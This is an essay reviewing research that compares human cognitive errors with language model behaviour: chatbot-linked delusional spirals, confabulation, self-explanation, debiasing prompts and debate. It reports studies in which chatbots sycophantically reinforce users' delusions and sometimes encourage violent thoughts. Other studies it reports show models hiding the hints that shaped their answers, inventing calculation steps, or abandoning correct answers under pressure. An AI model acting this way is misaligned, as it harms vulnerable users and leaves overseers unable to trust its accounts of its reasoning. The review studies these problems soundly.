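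The simulated user's only mistake is to treat a biased selection of facts as a fair one. She does not jump to conclusions or ignore evidence. The chatbot would support the opposite view just as readily if she expressed it, so it isn't defending a story. The simulation also leaves out much of ordinary life, since the user has no doctor, friend or newspaper to consult and never tires of hearing similar news.

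### Evidence from real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and its labels agreed moderately with their own. By these labels, more than 80% of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy and 15.5% of user messages showed signs of delusional thinking. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

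*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used about 390,000 messages from these conversations to test who influenced whom. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The chatbot's messages therefore help predict what the user writes later, but a change of subject could affect both.

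*AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language can increase over long conversations with a chatbot. It increased more for themes that involve interpretation, such as threats or the user's special importance, than for descriptions of experiences. Chatbots may therefore be especially likely to encourage people to turn ambiguous events into a story, which is the part of delusion closest to apophenia. But the study measured language, and people can write more about an idea without becoming more convinced of it.

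None of this evidence shows how often chatbots cause delusions. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases, and that serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. We cannot calculate a rate from these counts because they leave out people who had similar conversations without harm.

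They also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone already developing a delusion may spend more time talking to one, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no delusions, so their study can't compare users who showed delusions with users who didn't. An experiment could randomly assign volunteers to more or less agreeable chatbots and measure changes in mild false beliefs. Doing the same with delusions would be unethical, so evidence about the most serious harm will probably have to come from following users over time, including those who never become unwell.

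## How does model confabulation compare with confabulation in patients and in everyday self-explanation?

Clinical confabulation, the memory disorder that gave model confabulation its name, can be hard to spot. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome, a severe loss of memory that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition. When her doctor asked how her illness had begun, she replied that she had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother called the doctor, a story that only her age shows to be false.

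Damage to the frontal lobes, for example from a head injury or a burst aneurysm, can have the same effect. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was a patient in Schnider's clinic but believed she worked there. She kept walking out of therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see.

Both women mistook something from their past for something more recent, which is typical. Such patients often say they went to work as usual when doctors ask what they did the day before. In one study, bizarre or implausible stories made up less than 5% of confabulations. Patients can also act on old routines. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* describes a man with frontal damage who set off correctly for his workplace, then turned towards a place where he had worked for 25 years. When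 he got there, he could say where he should have been.

### Why do patients confabulate?

Schnider proposes that the brain normally checks whether a memory belongs to the present, and that this check has failed in patients like the psychiatrist. He tests this with a long series of pictures, in which people point out any picture that appears a second time. They then go through the same pictures again and report only the repeats within the new run. In the first run, people can identify repeats because they look familiar, but in the second run every picture looks familiar, so people have to remember whether they have already seen it in that run.

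Healthy people find this easy, and patients with amnesia who do not confuse reality do no worse in the second run than in the first. Patients who act on their confabulations make many more false alarms. They make more when they are more confused about the date and where they are, and fewer as they recover. The brain damage in 14 such patients overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that is active when healthy people do the repeated test. Electrical recordings suggest that the check happens 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, before the person consciously recognises it.

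The same area responds when an expected reward fails to arrive. In another test, patients predicted which of two faces would have a mark on its nose. Those with reality confusion learned the rule as well as other patients with memory loss, but had more trouble switching when the rule changed. This fits the behaviour of the psychiatrist, who kept looking for the patients she expected even though she never found them.

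One patient distrusted the second run of pictures so much that he answered "no" every time. When the researchers told him that recognising real repeats would count too, he made the usual false alarms. In signal detection terms, a very strict criterion had hidden his poor sensitivity.

The theory covers only some confabulation. Few of the patients who make false statements in conversation fail the picture test, and most people with this kind of brain damage never develop lasting confusion about reality. Dalla Barba and La Corte also doubt that a brain could verify a memory of last night's dinner in under 300 milliseconds. They think patients mistake repeated events for single ones. In an experiment that supports this, people studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients, unlike other patients with memory loss, tended to treat the repeated items as if they had seen them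 only once.

Another group of theories attributes confabulation to faulty retrieval. Remembering a particular event usually requires searching memory deliberately and checking what comes up. If frontal damage disrupts this process, patients may mistake the first association that comes to mind for a memory. Some confabulating patients do fail both Schnider's test and tests that require them to distinguish very similar pictures. But a general failure of deliberate search should also impair planning and mental control, and Schnider's patients did no worse on tests of these than other patients with memory loss. Jarrett (2008), in *Are brain damaged people who confabulate even trying to remember?*, reports Gian Zannino and colleagues' more radical suggestion that many patients are not using memory at all because they cannot select the right mental process for the question.

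Motivation might also play a part. The oldest version of this idea is that patients fill gaps to avoid embarrassment. If so, they should also make up answers to questions nobody could be expected to answer, such as what they did on 13 March 1985, but they generally say they don't know. A newer version is that patients replace an unhappy reality with a better one. *Confabulation: Constructing motivated memories*, a thesis from Durham University, studied 13 severely affected patients and found a positive bias in the spontaneous confabulations of one group. However, some patients' confabulations are unpleasant, and *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* found that positive emotion did not affect the check that Schnider describes. Schnider suggests a reasonable compromise in which motives influence what a patient confabulates about and the failed check explains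 why the patient acts on the confabulation.

### Patients and language models compared

Patients and models both tend to produce what is common or closely associated. The retrieval theory fits models best, since a model that credits Andrej Karpathy with a famous deep learning paper has, like a patient, treated a strong association as a fact. But the psychiatrist really had spent years seeing patients, while the three birthdays DeepSeek invented for Adam Kalai were never true.

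In both checks, familiarity can take the place of more specific information. Schnider's patients treat the familiarity of a picture as evidence that they have just seen it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a familiar name can switch off the default refusal even though the model lacks the fact in question. The defaults are opposite, though. On Schnider's theory, a memory counts as current unless the brain rejects it, while Haiku declines unless something allows it to answer. The patients also had a working check before their injury, and virtually all of those with orbitofrontal damage eventually regain it, whereas a model that confabulates has not lost a working check.

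Patients and models also confabulate about different subjects. Patients make mistakes about their own past, present and future, but can usually still answer questions about public events, such as what happened to Princess Diana. The best-known model confabulations are about public facts like these. Patients can also usually recognise when they can't answer a question, whereas DeepSeek guessed Kalai's birthday without knowing it.

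A model has no personal past to misremember and no obvious counterpart to the psychiatrist's conviction. She acted on her belief for weeks against the evidence around her, whereas DeepSeek gave a different birthday each time. Some model errors are much more stable, and a model that controls a computer can act on them, for instance by calling a software function it has invented. But any program acts on its instructions, so acting on an error is weak evidence of belief.

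The comparison works better if the definition of confabulation doesn't require it to be false. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* argues that the same faulty process can produce a true memory or a false one, so the process should define the disorder. A model that guesses a birthday is doing the same thing whether or not the guess is right.

### Invented reasons in people

A model does have one thing about itself to describe, which is how it reached an answer. People are often wrong about how they reached their own answers, even when they don't have the memory problems of Schnider's patients.

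The best-known example comes from a patient studied by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux in the 1970s. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controlled his speech and right hand, and a snow scene to the right half, which controlled his left hand. When they asked him to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which produced this explanation, had not seen the snow scene.

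*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes a patient who gets up after the right half of their brain sees the word "walk". The left half then supplies a fluent reason for getting up. Gazzaniga called the process that produces such reasons "the interpreter".

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that healthy people can also give mistaken explanations for their own behaviour. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what usually causes it, and have little direct access to the real cause. Observers who know only the situation tend to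 suggest the same reasons.

In experiments on choice blindness, people defend choices they never made. Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many explained why they had chosen the face they were now holding.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted this design to the human ratings used to train language models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written responses. In four trials each, the next page showed them the response they had rejected and asked why they preferred it. They reported only 9% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response for its accuracy, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

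Some of the other 91% of swaps did not completely fool people. By Wu's count, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications matched the original choice. Online workers may notice that something is wrong and carry on without mentioning it.

### Do models defend choices they did not make?

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons, and the next message matter-of-factly said it had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Most were much harder to fool than people, but they had an easier task because they could reread their first answer in the conversation, while the human participants could not look back.

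Wu then removed the reasons from the first answer, leaving only the choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, which suggests that it had been comparing texts rather than recalling a preference. But the change significantly increased acceptance in only four of the fifteen models, and six were still almost never fooled.

A different experiment is closer to the split-brain case, because something outside the model's control produces part of its behaviour. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), a program replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word as the model wrote it. In one trial, Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered that there are seven days in a week, but the program inserted "rowboat" at the start of the next sentence. The model apologised and explained that it had meant to write "That's all!" Gemma 3 27B explained an inserted "scarf" as an attempt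 to be playful. Another model blamed a typing error in the user's question.

Cetoli tested 19 models in this way, with about 10,000 trials for each. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of answers remarked on the odd word, but fewer than 0.1% of all answers stated that a word had been substituted. Most answers became repetitive or incoherent.

After a swap, every model's predictions of the next word became less certain. Cetoli takes this as a sign that the models registered the interference internally, but any strange word makes the rest of a sentence harder to predict, whoever wrote it. In principle, the models might still have detected the swap, because their calculations just before it had favoured "the". The tests used relatively small models in their default settings, so they do not show how the leading models of 2026 would respond.

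### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic found an invented explanation without altering the model's answer. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it replies immediately. One set of features estimates the sum, and another works out its exact last digit. For example, if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. If so, the explanation would describe how people add better than it describes how the model does.

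Anthropic also found that Claude made up some of its working on harder problems. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. If the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it to produce steps that led there.

### How often does written reasoning leave out the real cause?

Researchers call a model's written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what led to the answer. In a common test, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

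An early experiment of this kind closely resembles the stockings experiment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always listed first. The models began to favour the first answer, but their written reasoning did not mention the answer's position.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that in 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues, models often failed to acknowledge hints that had influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

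These percentages depend partly on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between studies therefore mean little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to be explained by differing definitions.

A model may also be aware of a hint that it leaves out of its answer. In a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that they recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that a short answer omits most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, these models differ from the split-brain patient, whose speaking hemisphere never had the relevant information.

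The order of events can also differ. The patient had already pointed to the shovel when he explained his choice, but a model can write its reasoning before it answers and may need that reasoning to reach the answer. Šekrst compares the reasoning of capable models to a press release that follows a decision, but also cites evidence that written reasoning influences the answer more when the problem is difficult or developers have trained the model to reason. The comparison with invented reasons therefore applies best to easy problems and to explanations that a model gives after it has answered.

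### Can models report anything accurate about themselves?

If models could only repeat human explanations, they should never correctly report an internal state that an experimenter has secretly changed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with "concept injection", in which researchers steer the model towards a concept during an unrelated conversation and ask whether it notices an injected thought. In one trial they injected the concept of text in capital letters, and the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

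According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of injected concepts and almost never reported one when there was none. Injecting the concept of shouting could make a model mention shouting by making related words more likely, even if the model had no access to its own state. This effect less clearly explains why a model would report an injection, so the correct detections are better evidence of such access than the descriptions of the concepts.

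Models may also have more access to their internal states than their answers suggest. The model in *Latent Introspection* (2026) normally said that nothing had been injected, whether or not the researchers had injected anything. When they explained how a model might detect an earlier injection, it detected 39.9% of them. Its false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so it had not just become more willing to say "yes".

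Other experiments compare a model's reports about itself with what an outsider could infer, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared people with observers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes two, with contrasting results. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than other models' answers did.

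Some developers try to avoid relying on self-reports by training a copy of the model to translate internal activity into English. A second copy turns the description back into activity, and training rewards the first copy if the result is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can pass this test by containing enough information to identify the activity, even if it is wrong about what the activity does. Such descriptions need independent checks, just as a person's stated reasons do.

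### A closer parallel than apophenia

The reasons people invent for their own choices may be a better comparison for model confabulation than apophenia, since making up a birthday doesn't involve seeing a false pattern. The split-brain patient and Claude 3.5 Haiku both gave explanations that were plausible, fluent and free of doubt but didn't match how they had produced their answers. Researchers can also run nearly the same experiment on people and models by controlling what causes a choice, asking for the reason, and comparing that reason with the cause.

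The most serious objection to this comparison is that the model's answer may not have been an explanation of its own behavior. The split-brain patient was making sense of something his own hand had just done. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is the standard textbook explanation of addition, and the model would probably have given it even if a calculator had done the sum. On this view, the reader mistakes a general explanation of addition for a report about the model.

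This objection works well for the arithmetic example, but less well for the "rowboat" one. No textbook explains why someone would write "rowboat" after stating the number of days in a week, so the model had to make up a reason to fit its own output. Relying on common explanations also doesn't separate models from people, if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people do it too.

The gap between answer and explanation has different causes in the patient and in Haiku. Surgery had cut the connection that would have carried information about the snow to the half of the patient's brain that controls speech. Haiku may never have developed such a connection, because its training could reward correct sums and human-sounding explanations without checking whether the explanations described how it computed the sums.

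## Do reasoning instructions that help people also help models?

Psychologists have tested many instructions for reducing errors of judgment, and the same instructions can be given to language models as prompts. An instruction can work by making people use evidence they had overlooked, or merely by hinting at the answer the experimenter wants. Both can look like an improvement if the first answer was wrong, but a hint that the experimenter wants a different answer does harm if the first answer was right.

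### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared two instructions for reducing bias. They told some participants to consider the opposite possibility and others to be as fair and unbiased as possible, in one experiment about evidence on social issues and another about impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more, even though the instruction to be fair makes it more obvious what the experimenter wants. Its effect therefore seems to come from more than showing participants the desired answer.

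Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, applied the idea to numerical guesses. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, then to date them again. Before the second round, half had to assume that their earlier estimate was "off the mark" and think of reasons why. The researchers averaged each pair of estimates, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. If an event happened in 1800, guesses of 1810 and 1780 average 1795, which is five years off. Averaging improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with the instruction and 0.3 without it, although 24% of the students who received the instruction became less accurate.

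In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis reanalysed the data and found that telling students to assume their first answer was wrong had no advantage over asking them to guess again. Students who just guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those told to assume it was wrong. The original measure was each student's median improvement across the 40 events. Repeated answers count as zero improvement, so they pulled that median towards zero. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging the two answers, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

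In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) accepted that the advantage depends on the measure. They argued that reluctance to change an answer is psychologically real and that the measure should reflect it. The instruction clearly made people change their answers, but it is uncertain whether it made them more accurate.

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, builds on this research by asking language models the title question after they answer. In one example, ChatGPT-4o had to assign either "Sara" or "John" to each word in a list. It gave Sara the words about home and family and John the words about work. After the follow-up question, it replied that it had followed gender stereotypes. In another example, it answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the "Glianorex", an organ that does not exist, and stated only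 after the follow-up that the disorder appeared to be fictional.

The third example concerned the claim that too much choice makes people less satisfied or stops them choosing. ChatGPT first explained the effect as if it were well established. After the follow-up question, it mentioned the controversy over whether the effect is real. A meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect close to zero. This is the best evidence that the question does more than elicit an apology, since ChatGPT could have sounded humble without adding relevant facts.

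Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results, but did not measure accuracy or include a control. All three first answers also had something wrong with them, so a model that replied "Yes, I could be wrong" to everything would have looked equally perceptive.

### When second-guessing spoils a correct answer

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and, when challenged, corrects half of its 20 errors. The challenge lowers accuracy if the model also changes more than 10 of its 80 correct answers (one in eight) to wrong ones.

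In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four leading models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and challenged their answers with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!". Some models abandoned correct answers while others strongly resisted, and their initial accuracy did not explain the difference. Saadat and Nemzer also describe an earlier experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, in which such challenges often made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. Laban and colleagues attribute this to models learning, from training on human preferences, to treat a challenge as a sign of error.

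Reasoning models can also drop a correct answer after simple questioning, without any new information. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) uses the term "self-doubt" for this. In a related example, a Claude 4.5 model correctly answered that Mars is the Red Planet, then switched to Venus when the user wrote that most people disagreed.

A model can take "Are you sure?" or "Could you be wrong?" as a hint that its answer is wrong. Lord and colleagues' participants got no such hint from being told to consider the opposite. An instruction to list reasons for and against an answer would probably be a weaker hint, especially if the user gave it before the model answered.

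A changed answer can still be a useful warning. *Second Guess* (2026) asks a small model a multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" to the options the second time. If the model picks the same answer both times, the program keeps it. Otherwise, the program abstains. This resembles the answer-twice check that Kalai and colleagues used.

### Trying to break a rule

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. Someone who suspected that the numbers had to go up by two might have tried 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, and heard "yes" both times. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so trying 1-2-3, which also fits, would have shown that the numbers didn't have to go up by two.

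Only six people got the rule right on their first announcement. About 64% of their tests contradicted their current guess, compared with 19% for the others. Wason saw this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test that fits a guess can also disprove it. If the rule is increasing *even* numbers and the guess is increasing numbers, 1-2-3 fits the guess but gets a "no".

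Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted the task for language models. Each game began with three numbers that fitted four possible rules. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, include both positive and negative numbers, and include a multiple of three. The model stated a guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted, 45 times in a row. The researchers also tried two methods developed for people:

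- *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to pick a feature of the example and propose numbers with the opposite feature.
- *Dual-Goal* asks the model to discover two rules, one for "DAX" sets and one for "MED" sets. DAX sets fit the hidden rule and MED sets are all the others, so an answer that would have been a "no" becomes an example of something the model is looking for.

The table shows the percentage of 80 games in which the model found the rule. The figures in brackets are the percentage of tests that contradicted its current guess, calculated from the published ratios.

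| Model | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (13%) | 36% (26%) | 40% (35%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (16%) | 48% (21%) | 58% (29%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (12%) | 61% (35%) | 60% (44%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% (24%) | 46% (32%) | 50% (38%) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (26%) | 59% (27%) | 58% (45%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (40%) | 78% (43%) | 78% (44%) |
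| **Without reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (26%) | 6% (23%) | 8% (36%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% (42%) | 29% (47%) | 13% (29%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (33%) | 36% (39%) | 10% (32%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% (27%) | 38% (33%) | 20% (35%) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (20%) | 16% (15%) | 14% (25%) |

Under the ordinary prompt, every model mostly proposed numbers that fitted its guess. Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal both helped all six reasoning models. The headline improvement in *Failing to Falsify*, from 42% to 56% on average, matches the results for these six models only. Without reasoning, the average rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal. Keeping track of two rules may be too much for a model that has to reply immediately.

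A model cannot find the hidden rule just by agreeing with the user, so these results are better evidence of improved reasoning than a model's admission that it might be wrong. But the increase in contradictory tests is weak evidence by itself, because Think-in-Opposites asks for them. A game also counted as a success if any of the 45 guesses was right, and the model received no feedback on its guesses, so an instruction that made the guesses more varied could have raised the score without improving how the model weighed the evidence.

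Trying to break the rule also may not explain all of the improvement. Models that proposed more contradictory tests tended to succeed more often, but Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success rate while barely changing its share of contradictory tests. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its share of contradictory tests fell from 33% to 12%. The model may have drawn better conclusions from less informative tests.

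### Training the habit into a model

Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models to think in opposites without the instruction. They recorded 72,000 tests that models had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, along with the models' reasoning, and trained models to produce the same responses to the ordinary prompt. The trained models did about as well on new rules as untrained models that received the instruction.

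The training also helped with a different task, in which the model has to find out which objects, called "blickets", switch on a machine when placed on it, and whether the machine needs one blicket or all of them. Prompting Qwen3-32B to think in opposites raised its success on this task from 57% to 86%. Models trained only on the number game also improved, but by less than models given the instruction for this task.

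In the last test, the researchers told models when they had answered a difficult mathematics problem incorrectly and gave them up to five more attempts. Training on the number game raised the smaller model's final score from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 30% to 40% on a harder set. The larger model's gains were small and not statistically significant. The improvements suggest that the training taught something more general than how to choose numbers. However, the researchers asked models to try again only after wrong answers, so the same training might make models quicker to abandon right ones.

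*Debias It Yourself* (2026) applies a similar approach to social bias. It turns methods for reducing prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who contradicts a stereotype, into step-by-step procedures and trains three models to use them. Bias also fell on benchmarks and kinds of bias not covered in training, and general reasoning did not suffer. Transfer is weaker evidence here than in the number game, because a model can often predict which answer will score well on a test of prejudice.

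### Thinking analytically

People who think more analytically tend to believe fewer conspiracy theories. Swami, Voracek and colleagues (2014), in *Analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories*, found this link in a survey of 990 British people, then reported experiments in which subtle prompts to think analytically lowered people's belief. Some participants rearranged scrambled sentences, and others read text in a hard-to-read font.

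The two experiments that other researchers later repeated failed to replicate. In *No evidence that priming analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) repeated the sentence task with 302 people and the font task with 488. They designed each study to have a 95% chance of detecting the original effect. Neither task lowered conspiracy belief or made people think more analytically, so a method that did increase analytical thinking might still lower conspiracy belief.

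A prompt for a model can be much more direct. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, told models from 2023 and 2024 to act as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice. One question, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky designed for people, has two versions:

- You receive $1,000, then choose between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more.
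- You receive $2,000, then choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

Both versions offer either $1,500 for certain or an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second, which violates the theory.

The instruction modestly improved the models' answers on preference questions like this one and on questions about probability and belief. Combining it with useful additional information did not reduce bias. The models also described their reasoning as analytical more often, but a model just told that it is a rational investor might do so regardless of how it reached its answer.

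For the preference questions, the instruction named the theory the researchers used to mark the answers, so the models could have improved by learning what counted as correct. This explanation is less convincing for the probability questions, where a model still has to work out the answer.

Asking a model to reason step by step works differently from asking a person to slow down, because a person can think silently before speaking, while a model gains extra computation by writing out intermediate steps. This is how GPT-4 avoided hasty answers about senators and prime numbers. However, in work cited by Jhaveri and colleagues, Ryan Liu and others found in 2025 that step-by-step reasoning can make models worse at tasks where thinking makes people worse.

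### Hearing the other side

Another person's opinion can be more useful than one's own second thoughts. When Herzog and Hertwig averaged a student's first estimate of a date with that of a randomly chosen student, accuracy improved by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 4.1 when they averaged it with the same student's reconsidered estimate. Estimates from two students also fell on opposite sides of the correct date more often than two from the same student (18% of the time, against 14%). The students never spoke to each other, and the benefit came from differences in their errors, which discussion might have reduced.

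In multi-agent debate, several copies of a language model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Because the copies have the same knowledge, they probably make similar mistakes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found on seven benchmarks that most of the improvement credited to debate came from taking a majority vote. They also proved that, under their mathematical model of debate, a round of discussion does not change the average chance that a copy is right, because discussion misleads copies as often as it corrects them. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate sometimes produced worse answers than a single model working alone, and that debating with a weaker model could make a stronger one less accurate.

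In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used 2,400 questions to separate the effect of debate from the effect of extra thinking time. In their control condition, three copies of a model reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a majority vote on the initial answers in two of the three models, and the gain in the third was smaller and uncertain. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate increased the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 points. Those errors would be especially hard to notice for anyone who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy.

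The researchers also made models answer immediately after reading the other copies' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among the answers that Qwen3.5-9B changed during debate, 65% had already changed to the final answer by this point, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. Its written reasoning therefore often came after the decision, as when people invent reasons for a choice they have already made. But the reasoning in other copies' messages generally influenced the models more than the bare answers did, although both effects varied by model.

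Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, tried to get the benefits of debate within a single model. They wanted to address how the wording of a question can suggest an answer. For example, a model asked which health risks scientists have proved MSG causes is more likely to describe risks than to explain that small doses are safe.

The MoLaCE method starts from pairs of questions such as "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful?" and the same question with "challenges" in place of "supports". It measures how the model's internal activity differs between the two questions in each pair, and uses the average difference as a direction for steering the model. It then runs several versions of the model, steered by different amounts towards one side or the other, and combines their predictions for each word, with weights that depend on the wording of the question.

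The table shows how often three small models answered a question correctly under all three wordings: the original, one slanted towards the truth or a claim, and one slanted the other way. In the debates, four copies of a model discussed each question for two rounds and then voted.

| Questions | Model | Ordinary | Debate | MoLaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Phi-3 Mini | 21% | 0.2% | 23% |
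| | Mistral 7B | 30% | 12% | 59% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 2% | 23% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | Phi-3 Mini | 34% | 29% | 54% |
| | Mistral 7B | 43% | 39% | 49% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 42% | 50% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Phi-3 Mini | 36% | 39% | 47% |
| | Mistral 7B | 56% | 58% | 79% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 52% | 69% |

Debate usually made the models less consistent, although it slightly helped two of them on BoolQ. MoLaCE did better than debate in every row, but it made Llama less reliable on academic questions than it was with no intervention. The comparison with debate on TruthfulQA may also be uneven. Nearly all the debate scores there are exact multiples of 1/99, which suggests the debates covered about 99 questions instead of the full set of nearly 800.

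MoLaCE reduces the influence of wording that suggests which answer the user wants. Mai and colleagues aimed at a similar result by adding written reminders to their prompts, which told models to compare proportions or consider other explanations. MoLaCE has little in common with a person hearing an opponent's case, since the versions of the model never exchange arguments.

### A prompt from apophenia research

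In *From human apophenia research to AI hallucination mitigation*, Scott Blain describes a four-step prompt he developed from his research on apophenia. It tells the model to acknowledge the limits of its knowledge (epistemic humility), mark what supports each claim (evidence tagging), question its own answer (verification questions) and state how confident it is (confidence calibration). Blain reports that the prompt reduced failures from seven out of seven to two out of seven, but he does not describe a trial of the same steps with people.

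In his example, Claude originally gave a list of references, about 90% of which were false, even though its reasoning included a reminder not to invent any. With the four-step prompt, it wrote that it could not confidently provide specific references, and instead named relevant researchers and suggested how to find their work.

Seven cases are far too few to estimate how well the prompt works. Two failures out of seven are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. If Blain chose the cases because Claude had failed on them, some might also have improved on a second run of the original prompt.

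In the example, Claude stopped giving references, much as models stopped inventing rules for random numbers once the prompt allowed them to answer "random". This is safer, but it doesn't suggest that Claude became better at telling real references from false ones, because a stricter criterion for giving references would explain the change at least as well as better checking. A larger trial could distinguish these explanations by including questions for which Claude knows real references and counting how many of those references it also withholds.

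## Can models be trained in calibration as forecasters are?

Weather forecasters state a probability of rain and soon find out whether it rained. They are well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) cites this finding alongside similar ones about expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who also get regular, unambiguous feedback.

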